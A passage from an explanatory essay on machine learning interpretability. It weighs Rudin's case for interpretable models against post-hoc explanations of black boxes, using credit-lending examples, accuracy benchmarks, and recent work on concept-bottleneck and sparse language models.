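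In either design, the weights of a simple classifier show exactly how it combines the concept scores, but not how the layers underneath produce them. Those scores can leak information, as they can in any other bottleneck.

Post-hoc bottlenecks tend to lose accuracy, and one remedy weakens the explanation. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested them as baselines for their own method in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*. On photographs of 200 bird species, the original network was 88% accurate and the post-hoc bottleneck 76%. A variant that adds a residual, an unreadable part that corrects the bottleneck's predictions, reached 85%. But its final prediction is the sum of the bottleneck's output and the residual's, so a reader who knows only the concept weights can't tell how much the residual contributed to a particular prediction, or whether it reversed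 the bottleneck's answer.

### A black box divided into readable parts

Ghosh and colleagues set out to blur the line between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model. They suppose that a black box contains several interpretable models, each of which applies to a different portion of the cases. Their method extracts these one at a time:

1. A selector sends each case either to a new readable model, called an expert, or onwards.
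2. The expert learns to reproduce the black box's outputs for its own cases, using only concepts, and expresses its reasoning as logical rules.
3. The program subtracts the expert's outputs from the black box's, and retrains the black box's last layers to predict what remains.
4. This retrained network, the residual, takes the place of the black box, and the procedure starts again.

They stop adding experts when the experts cover at least 90% of cases or when the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. This took three to six experts in their experiments. Different experts used different rules for the bay-breasted warbler, a bird species in the photographs. One rule included a grey leg and another a solid belly pattern, whereas an ordinary bottleneck used the same concepts for every photograph of the species.

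In all seven of the paper's comparisons, the complete system scored between 0.02 and 0.05 below the original black box on a scale from 0 to 1. On the bird photographs, the experts and the residual together scored 84%, compared with 88% for the original network. The paper reports that the experts do not reduce the black box's performance, but their score of 86% on these photographs leaves out the tenth of cases that the residual handles. Those are the hard cases, which the original network also tends to get wrong. Readable rules may be worth the lower performance in most cases.

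Each expert is trained as a mimic, since it learns from the black box's outputs, but it isn't global because it covers only its own portion of the cases. If the lender deployed such a system, an expert's rule would be exact for the applicants it decided, given their concept scores. Applicants sent to the residual would have no readable rule. The criteria therefore have to be applied to each case separately, and the system would be interpretable for perhaps 900 applicants out of 1,000.

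Even for those 900, part of the decision is unreadable because the selectors are neural networks. An applicant could learn which rule led to her refusal, but not why the system applied that rule to her and a different one to her neighbour. If she would have been approved under her neighbour's rule, the choice of rule is a large part of the reason for her refusal.

In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used the experts both to diagnose a black box and to replace it. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which the background usually indicated the answer. The network recognised 96% of waterbirds shown on water but only 67% of those on land. The experts' rules revealed the problem, since the rule for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". The researchers then retrained the network with extra layers designed to remove information about the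 background, and extracted new experts from it. These recognised around 90% of waterbirds in both settings, and their rules no longer mentioned the background. The same extraction procedure therefore produced experts that served first as evidence about another model and then as the model under test.

### When Shapley values reproduce an additive model

Shapley values are post-hoc and the curves of an additive model are ante-hoc, but for additive models the two contain the same information. Take a model that adds a baseline $\beta_0$ to one curve $f_j$ for each input, like the lender's explainable boosting machine without two-input terms. Write $\bar{f}_j$ for the average height of curve $j$ over all applicants. In the interventional version of Shapley values, the expected output when the lender knows only the inputs in $S$ is

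$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \bar{f}_j$$

Learning one more input, $i$, replaces $\bar{f}_i$ with $f_i(x_i)$. The change is the same whichever inputs the lender already knows, so averaging over all possible orders leaves it as it is:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \bar{f}_i$$

For the applicant with a debt of 16,000, the debt curve contributed −0.9 to the log-odds of repayment. If that curve averages −0.2 over all applicants, her Shapley value for debt is −0.7. A plot of every applicant's Shapley value against their debt would reproduce the debt curve, shifted up by 0.2. This works only if the explainer uses the log-odds, since the model isn't additive in the probabilities.

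The converse also holds, because a model's output always equals its average output plus the sum of its Shapley values. If each input's Shapley value depends on that input alone, the output is a sum of one-input functions, so the model is additive. An analyst who plots a black box's Shapley values for all possible cases will therefore get a single clean curve for every input only if the black box is additive.

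For the lender's ensemble, the points would scatter, because two applicants with the same debt can have different Shapley values for debt. The same happens in a model that outputs only the product $x_1 x_2$ from Tan and colleagues' artificial data. The inputs are independent and average zero, so the expected output is zero when only one input is known, and each input's Shapley value is half the product. When $x_1$ is 0.5, its Shapley value is 0.25 if $x_2$ is 1 and −0.25 if $x_2$ is −1.

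Averaging these values over $x_2$ gives zero for every $x_1$. The best additive mimic of this model, which leaves out the product, has the same curve for $x_1$. The two curves match for any model whose inputs are independent. Such a model splits into one-input parts and interactions that average to zero over each of their inputs. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its inputs, and averaging over the other inputs then removes it. This leaves the curve of the additive mimic with the smallest mean squared distance from the black box.

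An analyst can therefore build a global mimic by averaging enough local explanations, without fitting a separate model. If the black box is additive, this recovers the model's own curves exactly, up to a vertical shift. If it isn't, averaging discards the interactions that the individual Shapley values included. In both cases the analyst works on a trained model, so the timing of the explanation alone doesn't show whether the reconstruction is exact or approximate.

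## The argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

A lender that can explain its ensemble only approximately could instead stop using it. Rudin urges organisations to do so wherever a decision deeply affects someone's life, as decisions about parole, medical treatment and credit do. Her argument has three premises:

1. An approximate explanation of a black box is sometimes wrong about the black box.
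2. High-stakes decisions need explanations that are right.
3. For structured data, there is usually an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box.

Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with explanations attached. Her argument depends mainly on the premise that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes on structured data, which here means tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as income and debt. Without that premise, a lender would have to weigh better explanations against worse predictions. Rudin allows that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but says she has not come across one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

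### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin also states the first premise more strongly when she says that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box completely, she argues, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. This argument fits the kind of explanation she means, a separate model meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, which is close to a global mimic. A single tree can match an ensemble exactly, but it may be far too large to explain anything.

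The stronger claim fails for explanations with a narrower scope. If the lender resubmits an application with a debt of 12,000 and the ensemble approves it, the counterfactual is correct, yet nobody could rebuild the ensemble's 500 trees from it. Rudin also objects that the smallest change in a counterfactual differs from person to person. One applicant might find it easier to pay off 4,000 of debt and another to earn 2,000 more, and a program that searches for the nearest approved application has no information about which is easier for a given applicant.

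Her conclusion requires only the weaker premise that approximate explanations are sometimes wrong. The randomisation tests of saliency maps and the dispute over COMPAS both support it.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think the network had recognised the dog for a good reason.

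### What a wrong explanation costs

If a mimic agrees with a black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. Rudin argues that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't know whether to trust the model either. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas in high-stakes decisions a single error could be too many.

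A wrong explanation matters more when its reader can't check it. Tan and colleagues' additive mimic of a FICO network was only approximate, but it led them to a suspicious input, and they confirmed the fault by querying the network itself. An applicant who has been refused credit can't query the lender's model. The argument for interpretable models is therefore strong when a lender gives applicants reasons for its decisions, and weaker when its own analysts use explanations as leads to investigate.

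Rudin also describes practical problems that have little to do with fidelity. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A scorecard lets the judge see such an omission and gives a scale for correcting it. Rudin reproduces one that uses a few facts about age and prior arrests to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A score of 1 means a 50% risk and a score of 2 means 73.1%, because each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A judge who thinks an unlisted circumstance matters as much as a one-point item can see roughly how much it would change the risk.

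Typing errors are another problem. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%. With three answers it is 3%. This is a good argument for models with few inputs, whether or not they are interpretable. Publishing COMPAS would probably make it interpretable, as Rudin notes, but would not reduce typing errors.

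### DARPA's chart

Many people reject the premise about accuracy because they think models lose accuracy as they become easier to understand. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI included a chart of this supposed trade-off, with learning methods arranged along a smooth slope. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asks which methods belong on it, since it would be unfair to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate by comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Arrieta and colleagues drew a similar chart in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* in 2019. They called it a "tentative representation" and warned that more complex models are not inherently more accurate.

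Rudin also objects that the chart assumes a fixed dataset, when analysts normally improve their data after seeing the first results. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find false assumptions about the data and correcting them. The most accurate models the team found were sparse. This is an advantage of readable models during development, but a weaker reason to deploy one, because a black box trained on the corrected data would benefit too.

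### What the comparisons found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Whether that is enough depends on how much the lost predictive power matters for the decision.

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of the following holds:

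- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

and it proved in under a minute that no other rule list built from the same conditions did better. On the data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS. That is an embarrassing result for a commercial product with more than 130 inputs. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning model. For that, Rudin relies on other studies of re-arrest, in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate.

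Rudin's example from credit is a closer test. FICO asked entrants to its 2018 competition to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the explained models. Tan and colleagues' additive student also predicted as well as their network on FICO data.

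In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets, tuning each model, in a total of 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. The lack of a strict trade-off contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a few datasets.

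Additive models do badly when inputs matter mainly in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes this limitation but still calls them competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Koike's results in *BAM* (2026) show how much the dataset matters. The table compares four models on three of his six datasets. "Pairs" means functions of two inputs.

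| Model | Bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | Adult census data (AUC, higher is better) | Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| Explainable boosting machine, single curves | 99.8 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| Explainable boosting machine with pairs | 49.4 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| BAM, 15 simple pairs | 66.0 | 0.912 | 0.824 |

On the diabetes data, a linear model predicts almost as well as any other model in the table. Adding pairwise interactions halves the boosting machine's error on the bicycle rental data. Tan and colleagues' additive student failed to reproduce a network on similar data. In a study of bicycle traffic in four cities, Obster found that the more interpretable models tended to predict less well.

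Koike doubts that the boosting machine is readable. He argues that its curves and heat maps can be too irregular for anyone to check against what experts know. His own model uses 15 pairs of features and allows each pair only one smooth hill or valley. It predicts rentals much better than single curves do, but it predicts less well than the boosting machine with pairs on all three datasets. If he is right about readability, some of the evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from models that are interpretable mainly in form, and the trade-off reappears when developers insist on shapes that people can follow.

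The black boxes have also improved. Rudin took boosted decision trees as the standard to match, and since 2025 tabular foundation models have overtaken them. *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on one such model, reproduces a leaderboard from October 2026 that covers 142 datasets and 41 methods. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win ten times out of eleven (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, *TabArena*, 2025). Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, so for datasets where the task was to predict a number, the table also shows each method's average gap from the best method on each dataset.

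| Method | Elo rating, all 142 datasets | Average gap from the best, 44 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,429 | 3.5% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), tuned | 1,092 | 10.5% |
| Linear model, tuned | 874 | 25.3% |
| Random forest, untuned | 873 | 16.1% |

By these ratings, tuned boosted trees should beat a tuned linear model on about 78% of datasets, and the foundation model should beat it on 96%. The gap in error is also large. These results count against linear models, but they don't refute Rudin, because the leaderboard includes no additive model with curves and no program that searches for the best possible rule list. The tuned linear model also has about the same rating as an untuned random forest, which is much like the lender's 500 trees. How much accuracy the lender would give up therefore depends heavily on which black box it would otherwise use.

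Credit researchers still describe a choice between performance and interpretability. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) contrasts logistic regression, which is easy to interpret but may predict less well, with tree ensembles. The results above suggest that this contrast leaves out the strongest interpretable models. There is good evidence that those models can be about as accurate as boosted trees on ordinary tabular data, but much less evidence that they can match foundation models, or match black-box models on data dominated by interactions.

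Finding the best interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best at predicting numbers. When the task was to choose between two classes, as the lender must, no method was reliably best, so a developer has to try several. Methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise, but argues that in high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs this. Her argument is persuasive for a bail system, but less so for a small organisation with no one trained to build such models.

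### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. For a given dataset, she considers all the models that come close to the accuracy of the best one and calls them the Rashomon set, a name taken from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $b$ is the best black box and $\theta$ is the loss of accuracy that someone would tolerate, the set is

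$$R(\theta) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \text{error}(h) \le \text{error}(b) + \theta \,\}$$

With finite data, it is often impossible to tell which of many different models is best. A large and varied set of good models probably contains some that a simpler function could approximate well, and so probably contains simple models. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform about equally well on the same data despite working differently.

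For example, the lender's 90% accuracy figure comes from 1,000 test applicants, so its standard error is about one percentage point. A readable model that scores 89% on a test of that size might be just as accurate on future applicants.

The argument gives reason to expect an accurate interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee one. A set of accurate models could contain ten thousand networks that all depend on the same interaction between six inputs, and no short decision tree. By the same reasoning, interpretable models should struggle more when the inputs nearly determine the outcome. A clear photograph of a bird nearly settles its species, so a model that misses fine details will be less accurate than one that detects them. Loan repayment, by contrast, depends partly on illnesses and lost jobs that no application form can predict, so many different models reach the same limit on accuracy.

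Having many good models to choose from can also make individual decisions arbitrary. If two lending models are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants but make entirely different mistakes, they disagree about 200 people, and whether those people get a loan depends on which model the lender happened to pick. Reading the chosen model shows exactly why it refused an applicant, but not why the lender chose it over an equally accurate model that would have approved her.

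Interpretable models differ from one another in the same way. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar performance can show visibly different patterns. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describes several ways in which the data fail to determine a single set of curves. In the simplest case, a developer could add 0.5 to every point on the income curve and subtract 0.5 from every point on the debt curve without changing any prediction. Software can prevent this by centring each curve, but correlated inputs cause a similar problem that centring can't fix. John urges caution about calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

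Rudin sees the variety of equally accurate models as an opportunity, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. This is reasonable as long as they remember that the curves describe the chosen model, and that another equally accurate model might have led them to a different explanation of why people repay.

### Images and text

The premise about accuracy covers only structured data, and Rudin's claims about images are more cautious. She says there is no clear definition of interpretability for computer vision, since limiting the number of pixels a model uses would make no sense. Her main example is the prototype network, which she describes as about as accurate as the black boxes its developers started from. She also says its explanations are the model's actual computations. That is true of the final step, a weighted sum of similarities, but an opaque network computes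 the similarities.

Concept bottlenecks have a mixed record on accuracy. Their record is better on Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays than on photographs of birds. They can also leak information through their concepts, so even when a bottleneck is as accurate as an ordinary network, its explanations may be wrong.

The example closest to text in Rudin's article is the New York power grid, where the raw data included repair tickets. Her team built meaningful features from the data and trained sparse models on them. This is sensible when a few facts in a document matter, but finding those facts is easier than judging the document as a whole.

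### A defence from medicine

The strongest recent reply to critics of post-hoc explanation comes from medicine, where much of the data consists of images. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that such explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can still be useful. It therefore disputes the premise that high-stakes decisions need correct explanations.

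They point out that a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis often doesn't match the mental process that produced it, and patients and colleagues rely on it anyway. They also cite the philosopher Páez, who observes that idealised scientific models can help people understand things despite being literally false. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it helps a doctor predict what a system will do and decide when to follow it.

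The evidence they cite from user studies points both ways. In favour of post-hoc explanations:

- Senoner and colleagues (2024) had radiologists look for lung lesions in chest x-rays with the help of an AI system. Radiologists who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who used the system without maps. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.
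- Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI system in some cases.

Against them:

- Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that empty explanations, which gave no information about a recommendation, produced levels of reported trust similar to those of genuine ones.
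- Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations failed to reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without looking further, and sometimes increased it.
- Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people working with an AI system sometimes did worse with explanations than without.

In response to the unfavourable results, Hatherley and colleagues argue that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. They say designers can reduce these risks, for instance by making doctors record their own judgment, or wait thirty seconds, before they see the AI's recommendation. They also suggest supplementing explanations with information about a system's reliability, its training data and the safeguards its developers used.

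The case against rejecting post-hoc explanations outright is convincing. Radiologists in at least one study, by Senoner and colleagues, made better decisions with saliency maps, even though critics are right that these maps don't show how a network uses the regions they highlight. But that study compared an explained black box with an unexplained one, whereas Rudin compares an explained black box with an interpretable model. The defence of post-hoc explanations is therefore relevant to a hospital that has no interpretable model as accurate as its x-ray network, but it gives a lender with a good additive model no reason to keep its ensemble.

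Hatherley and colleagues ask why anyone should hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard than a doctor's explanations. One answer is that a lender may be able to replace its model with an equally good one whose reasoning is open to inspection, while nobody can replace a doctor in that way.

How people intend to use an explanation also matters. A radiologist deciding whether to follow a recommendation may need only a rough indication of the reasons for it, but a loan applicant wants to know how to get a different decision next time. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that a justification which differs from the real reason can't reliably guide action. They imagine a manager who blames a shortage of money for rejecting a proposal when he is really worried about his own role. Finding the money wouldn't change his decision. Similarly, an applicant who pays off her debt on the lender's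 advice won't improve her chances if the ensemble rejected her because of her postcode.

Explanations are also supposed to reveal when a model has learned something irrelevant. Rudin mentions a network for reading x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. This is a surprising concession to the methods she criticises, and it may be too generous, since Hatherley and colleagues cite later work by Adebayo and others, who found that post-hoc explanations may fail to detect such patterns.

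Some researchers want to give up post-hoc explanation where the explanations are for ordinary users. The title of a 2024 preprint by Swamy, Frej and Käser states that the future of human-centric explainable AI "is not post-hoc explanations". The user studies don't support such a general rule, and neither does the test that Xuan and colleagues ran on transparent models. Their participants got more from a plot extracted from the model than from the model itself, and the plot was an accurate post-hoc explanation. A lender that deploys an interpretable model may still need to extract explanations from it, because applicants may not understand the model's reasons even when those reasons are correct.

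### What the argument implies for a mimic

Rudin's argument supports a mimic that the lender deploys in place of the ensemble, but if the ensemble stays in use, the mimic is the kind of explanation she criticises. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms suit a mimic, since "most applicants whose debt exceeds half their income are refused" can be a true summary of the ensemble's decisions even if the ensemble's trees work in some other way.

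A lender that deploys the mimic gets exact explanations, but needs to know whether the mimic is accurate enough. The small tree with 95% fidelity would make 40 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants than the ensemble if its disagreements with the ensemble were independent of the ensemble's mistakes. The lender can measure the actual difference on past borrowers. It should also test a tree and an additive model trained directly on repayment records, since Rudin's argument gives no reason to prefer one source of training data over another. In past experiments, mimics sometimes did better than models trained on the labels and sometimes did worse.

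A good mimic also weakens the case for keeping the black box. A mimic can lose accuracy only where it disagrees with the black box, so a readable mimic with 98% fidelity is at most two percentage points less accurate on cases like those tested. A company that advertises such a mimic has shown that a readable model of nearly equal accuracy exists, and it needs some further reason not to use that model instead.

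A readable model can be as accurate as the ensemble even if the two disagree about 200 applicants in 1,000. So a developer who fails to find a good mimic hasn't shown that the ensemble is necessary. If she wants a readable model to deploy, it doesn't need to match the ensemble's predictions that closely.

### Putting the preference into practice

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity gradually, measuring the gain at each step. The lender could begin with a scorecard or a short tree, replace the points with curves, add terms for a few pairs of inputs, and only then try boosted trees or a foundation model. If most of the improvement comes from the curves, the lender can stop there. If accuracy jumps only at the last step, the lender knows how much accuracy it would lose by choosing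 an interpretable model.

Rudin proposes two rules for the use of black-box models. The stronger would forbid organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Someone would have to decide what "equally well" means before enforcing the stronger rule, and a test on 1,000 cases can't distinguish models that differ by a percentage point. Rudin also admits that the rule could discourage companies from taking part if regulators applied it too broadly. The weaker rule is easier to enforce but easier to evade. A company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to look hard for an interpretable rival, and could report the accuracy of one badly tuned decision tree. Letting outside teams compete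 on the same data, as FICO did, would be a better test.

Companies have a commercial reason to resist both rules, since nobody will pay for each use of a rule list that fits on a card. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She answers the objection that people would game a published model by arguing that a well-designed score rewards changes that actually lower the risk. This is truer of debt than of age or address, which applicants can't change in ways that lower their risk.

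*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites the European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as reasons for the growing demand for interpretable models. But Rudin reads European rules as requiring only an explanation, not an interpretable model, and says it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. The sentence she quotes from Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", but doesn't mention explanations.

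American lending law, as Hall and colleagues describe it, specifies what a refusal notice must contain but doesn't require the lender to say how an input counted against the applicant, so a lender can still use a black box. But a lender that takes its reasons from a mimic risks sending a notice that names an input it never considered, because the mimic may rely on postcode when the black box used income. A lender that uses a scorecard can take the reasons from the items on which the applicant lost points.

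## The three notions applied to large language models

The lender's ensemble has two possible outputs, approve and refuse, so a small tree can try to copy it. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. A decision tree of depth three could produce at most eight different tokens, whatever text came before.

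No existing language model is both simple enough for a person to work through by hand and able to write a usable letter. Researchers have instead made parts of language models interpretable, so "ante-hoc", "post-hoc" and "mimic" now usually describe a layer or component rather than a whole model.

### Language models with named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts to existing language models. They began with classification, such as sorting restaurant reviews into positive and negative. ChatGPT supplied a list of concepts, such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes", and a separate program scored how closely each review matched each concept. They trained the network to reproduce these scores, then fitted a sparse linear model that predicts the class from them. On four datasets, the classifier's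 accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary network's, and slightly higher on two of them.

This is less impressive because, before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text's true label, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. A favourable review that complains about prices therefore gets a target of zero for "overpriced". The training labels contain leakage, so the network learns to detect something like "overpriced, in a negative review". Human raters gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 for how well concepts fitted the texts that activated them most, but this test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the texts for "overpriced" could all be negative reviews about high prices.

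Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information missing from the list. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the language model Llama3-8B a layer of unnamed neurons alongside the named concepts. To stop these neurons from duplicating the concepts, they trained a classifier to guess the concept from the neurons, and trained the neurons to make the classifier fail.

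They tested whether people could steer the model by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero. They counted how often the resulting text fitted the chosen concept, and also measured its perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text (lower is better).

| Training texts | Fits the chosen concept | Same, without the classifier step | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary model |
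|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar, but perplexity doubled on the Yelp reviews. The news model also had only four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Knowing that a passage is about sport barely narrows down its next word, so the prediction must depend mostly on the unnamed neurons.

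### Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used more than 33,000 named concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, trained an eight-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B from scratch on about 1.35 trillion tokens that a program had labelled with these concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into named concepts $\hat{k}$, unnamed concepts $\hat{u}$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The last step is linear, so the logit of any token $y$ is exactly

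$$\text{logit}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the list of output weights for that token.

The labels record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, typically of about 150 tokens. Training therefore combines the network's estimates for single tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Other terms in the training objective train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, without overlapping them.

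Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, which helps explain the influence of the input. The mask is a better baseline for Integrated Gradients than a black pixel is for images, because the network has learned to treat the mask as missing information.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if it meets five conditions:

- The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
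- The explanation predicts the effect of changing those variables, to within a set tolerance.
- Training has prepared the model for such changes.
- The human descriptions of the variables are accurate.
- The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction.

They say that meeting these conditions doesn't make the whole model understandable. The concept layer contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest are in the network that produces the concept scores, which is as opaque as the image network in an ordinary concept bottleneck.

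Concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the logits, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. Suppose the named concepts add 2 to a token's logit, the unnamed ones add 5 and the remainder adds 1. Concepts then account for 87.5% of the total, but named concepts account for only 25%. A language model judge rated the named concepts 3.77 out of 5 for how well their names matched the tokens they promote.

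At the end of the main training run, steering the network towards a concept produced text that expressed it more strongly than prompting for it did (1.07 against 0.91, out of 2). But the text was much less fluent (0.97 against 1.59), and steering did not work at any strength for roughly a third of concepts. Extra training on steering raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for fluency.

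By Guide Labs' own figures, Steerling's base version averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size average 57.8%, and their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap is wider for versions trained to follow instructions, with Steerling averaging 33.6% and five other models 45.4% on a somewhat different set of tests.

The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because those models also differ in their training data and design. Madsen and colleagues isolated this effect in smaller experiments by training the same network with and without the concept layer. They report that the layer has a small effect on how error falls with computation, and that this effect doesn't grow with size. But the concept layer made up most of the smallest networks, which made them perform unusually badly and so made the improvement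 with size look steeper, a bias the researchers acknowledge. Their result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a concept layer would reduce performance in the largest models.

An exact explanation of each token is also not enough to explain a decision. If a lender used Steerling to write a refusal letter, the concept scores could show why the model wrote the word "debt", but not whether the applicant would have been approved with less debt.

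### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried instead to make the inside of the network readable. They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer and fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

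They then looked for the part of the network, or circuit, that performs each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

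The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the position where the quoted text has to end.

By understanding another circuit in this way, the researchers could predict the network's mistakes. The network closes a nested list with one bracket or two depending on the average of a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the network did fail on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way. This is better evidence than a high fidelity score, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had used to construct it.

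Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say that training interpretable frontier models this way is infeasible. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary networks. That may make the work easier to automate, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

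The sparsity is ante-hoc because the developer imposes it during training, while the circuits are post-hoc because they come from pruning the finished network. The circuits can still be faithful, as can short rules extracted from a large tree.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most developers don't impose sparsity, so anyone who wants to understand their models has to start from a dense network. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

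A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It is a small network that takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one point in the language model, which are the numbers the model has computed there, and rewrites them as a sum of a few features:

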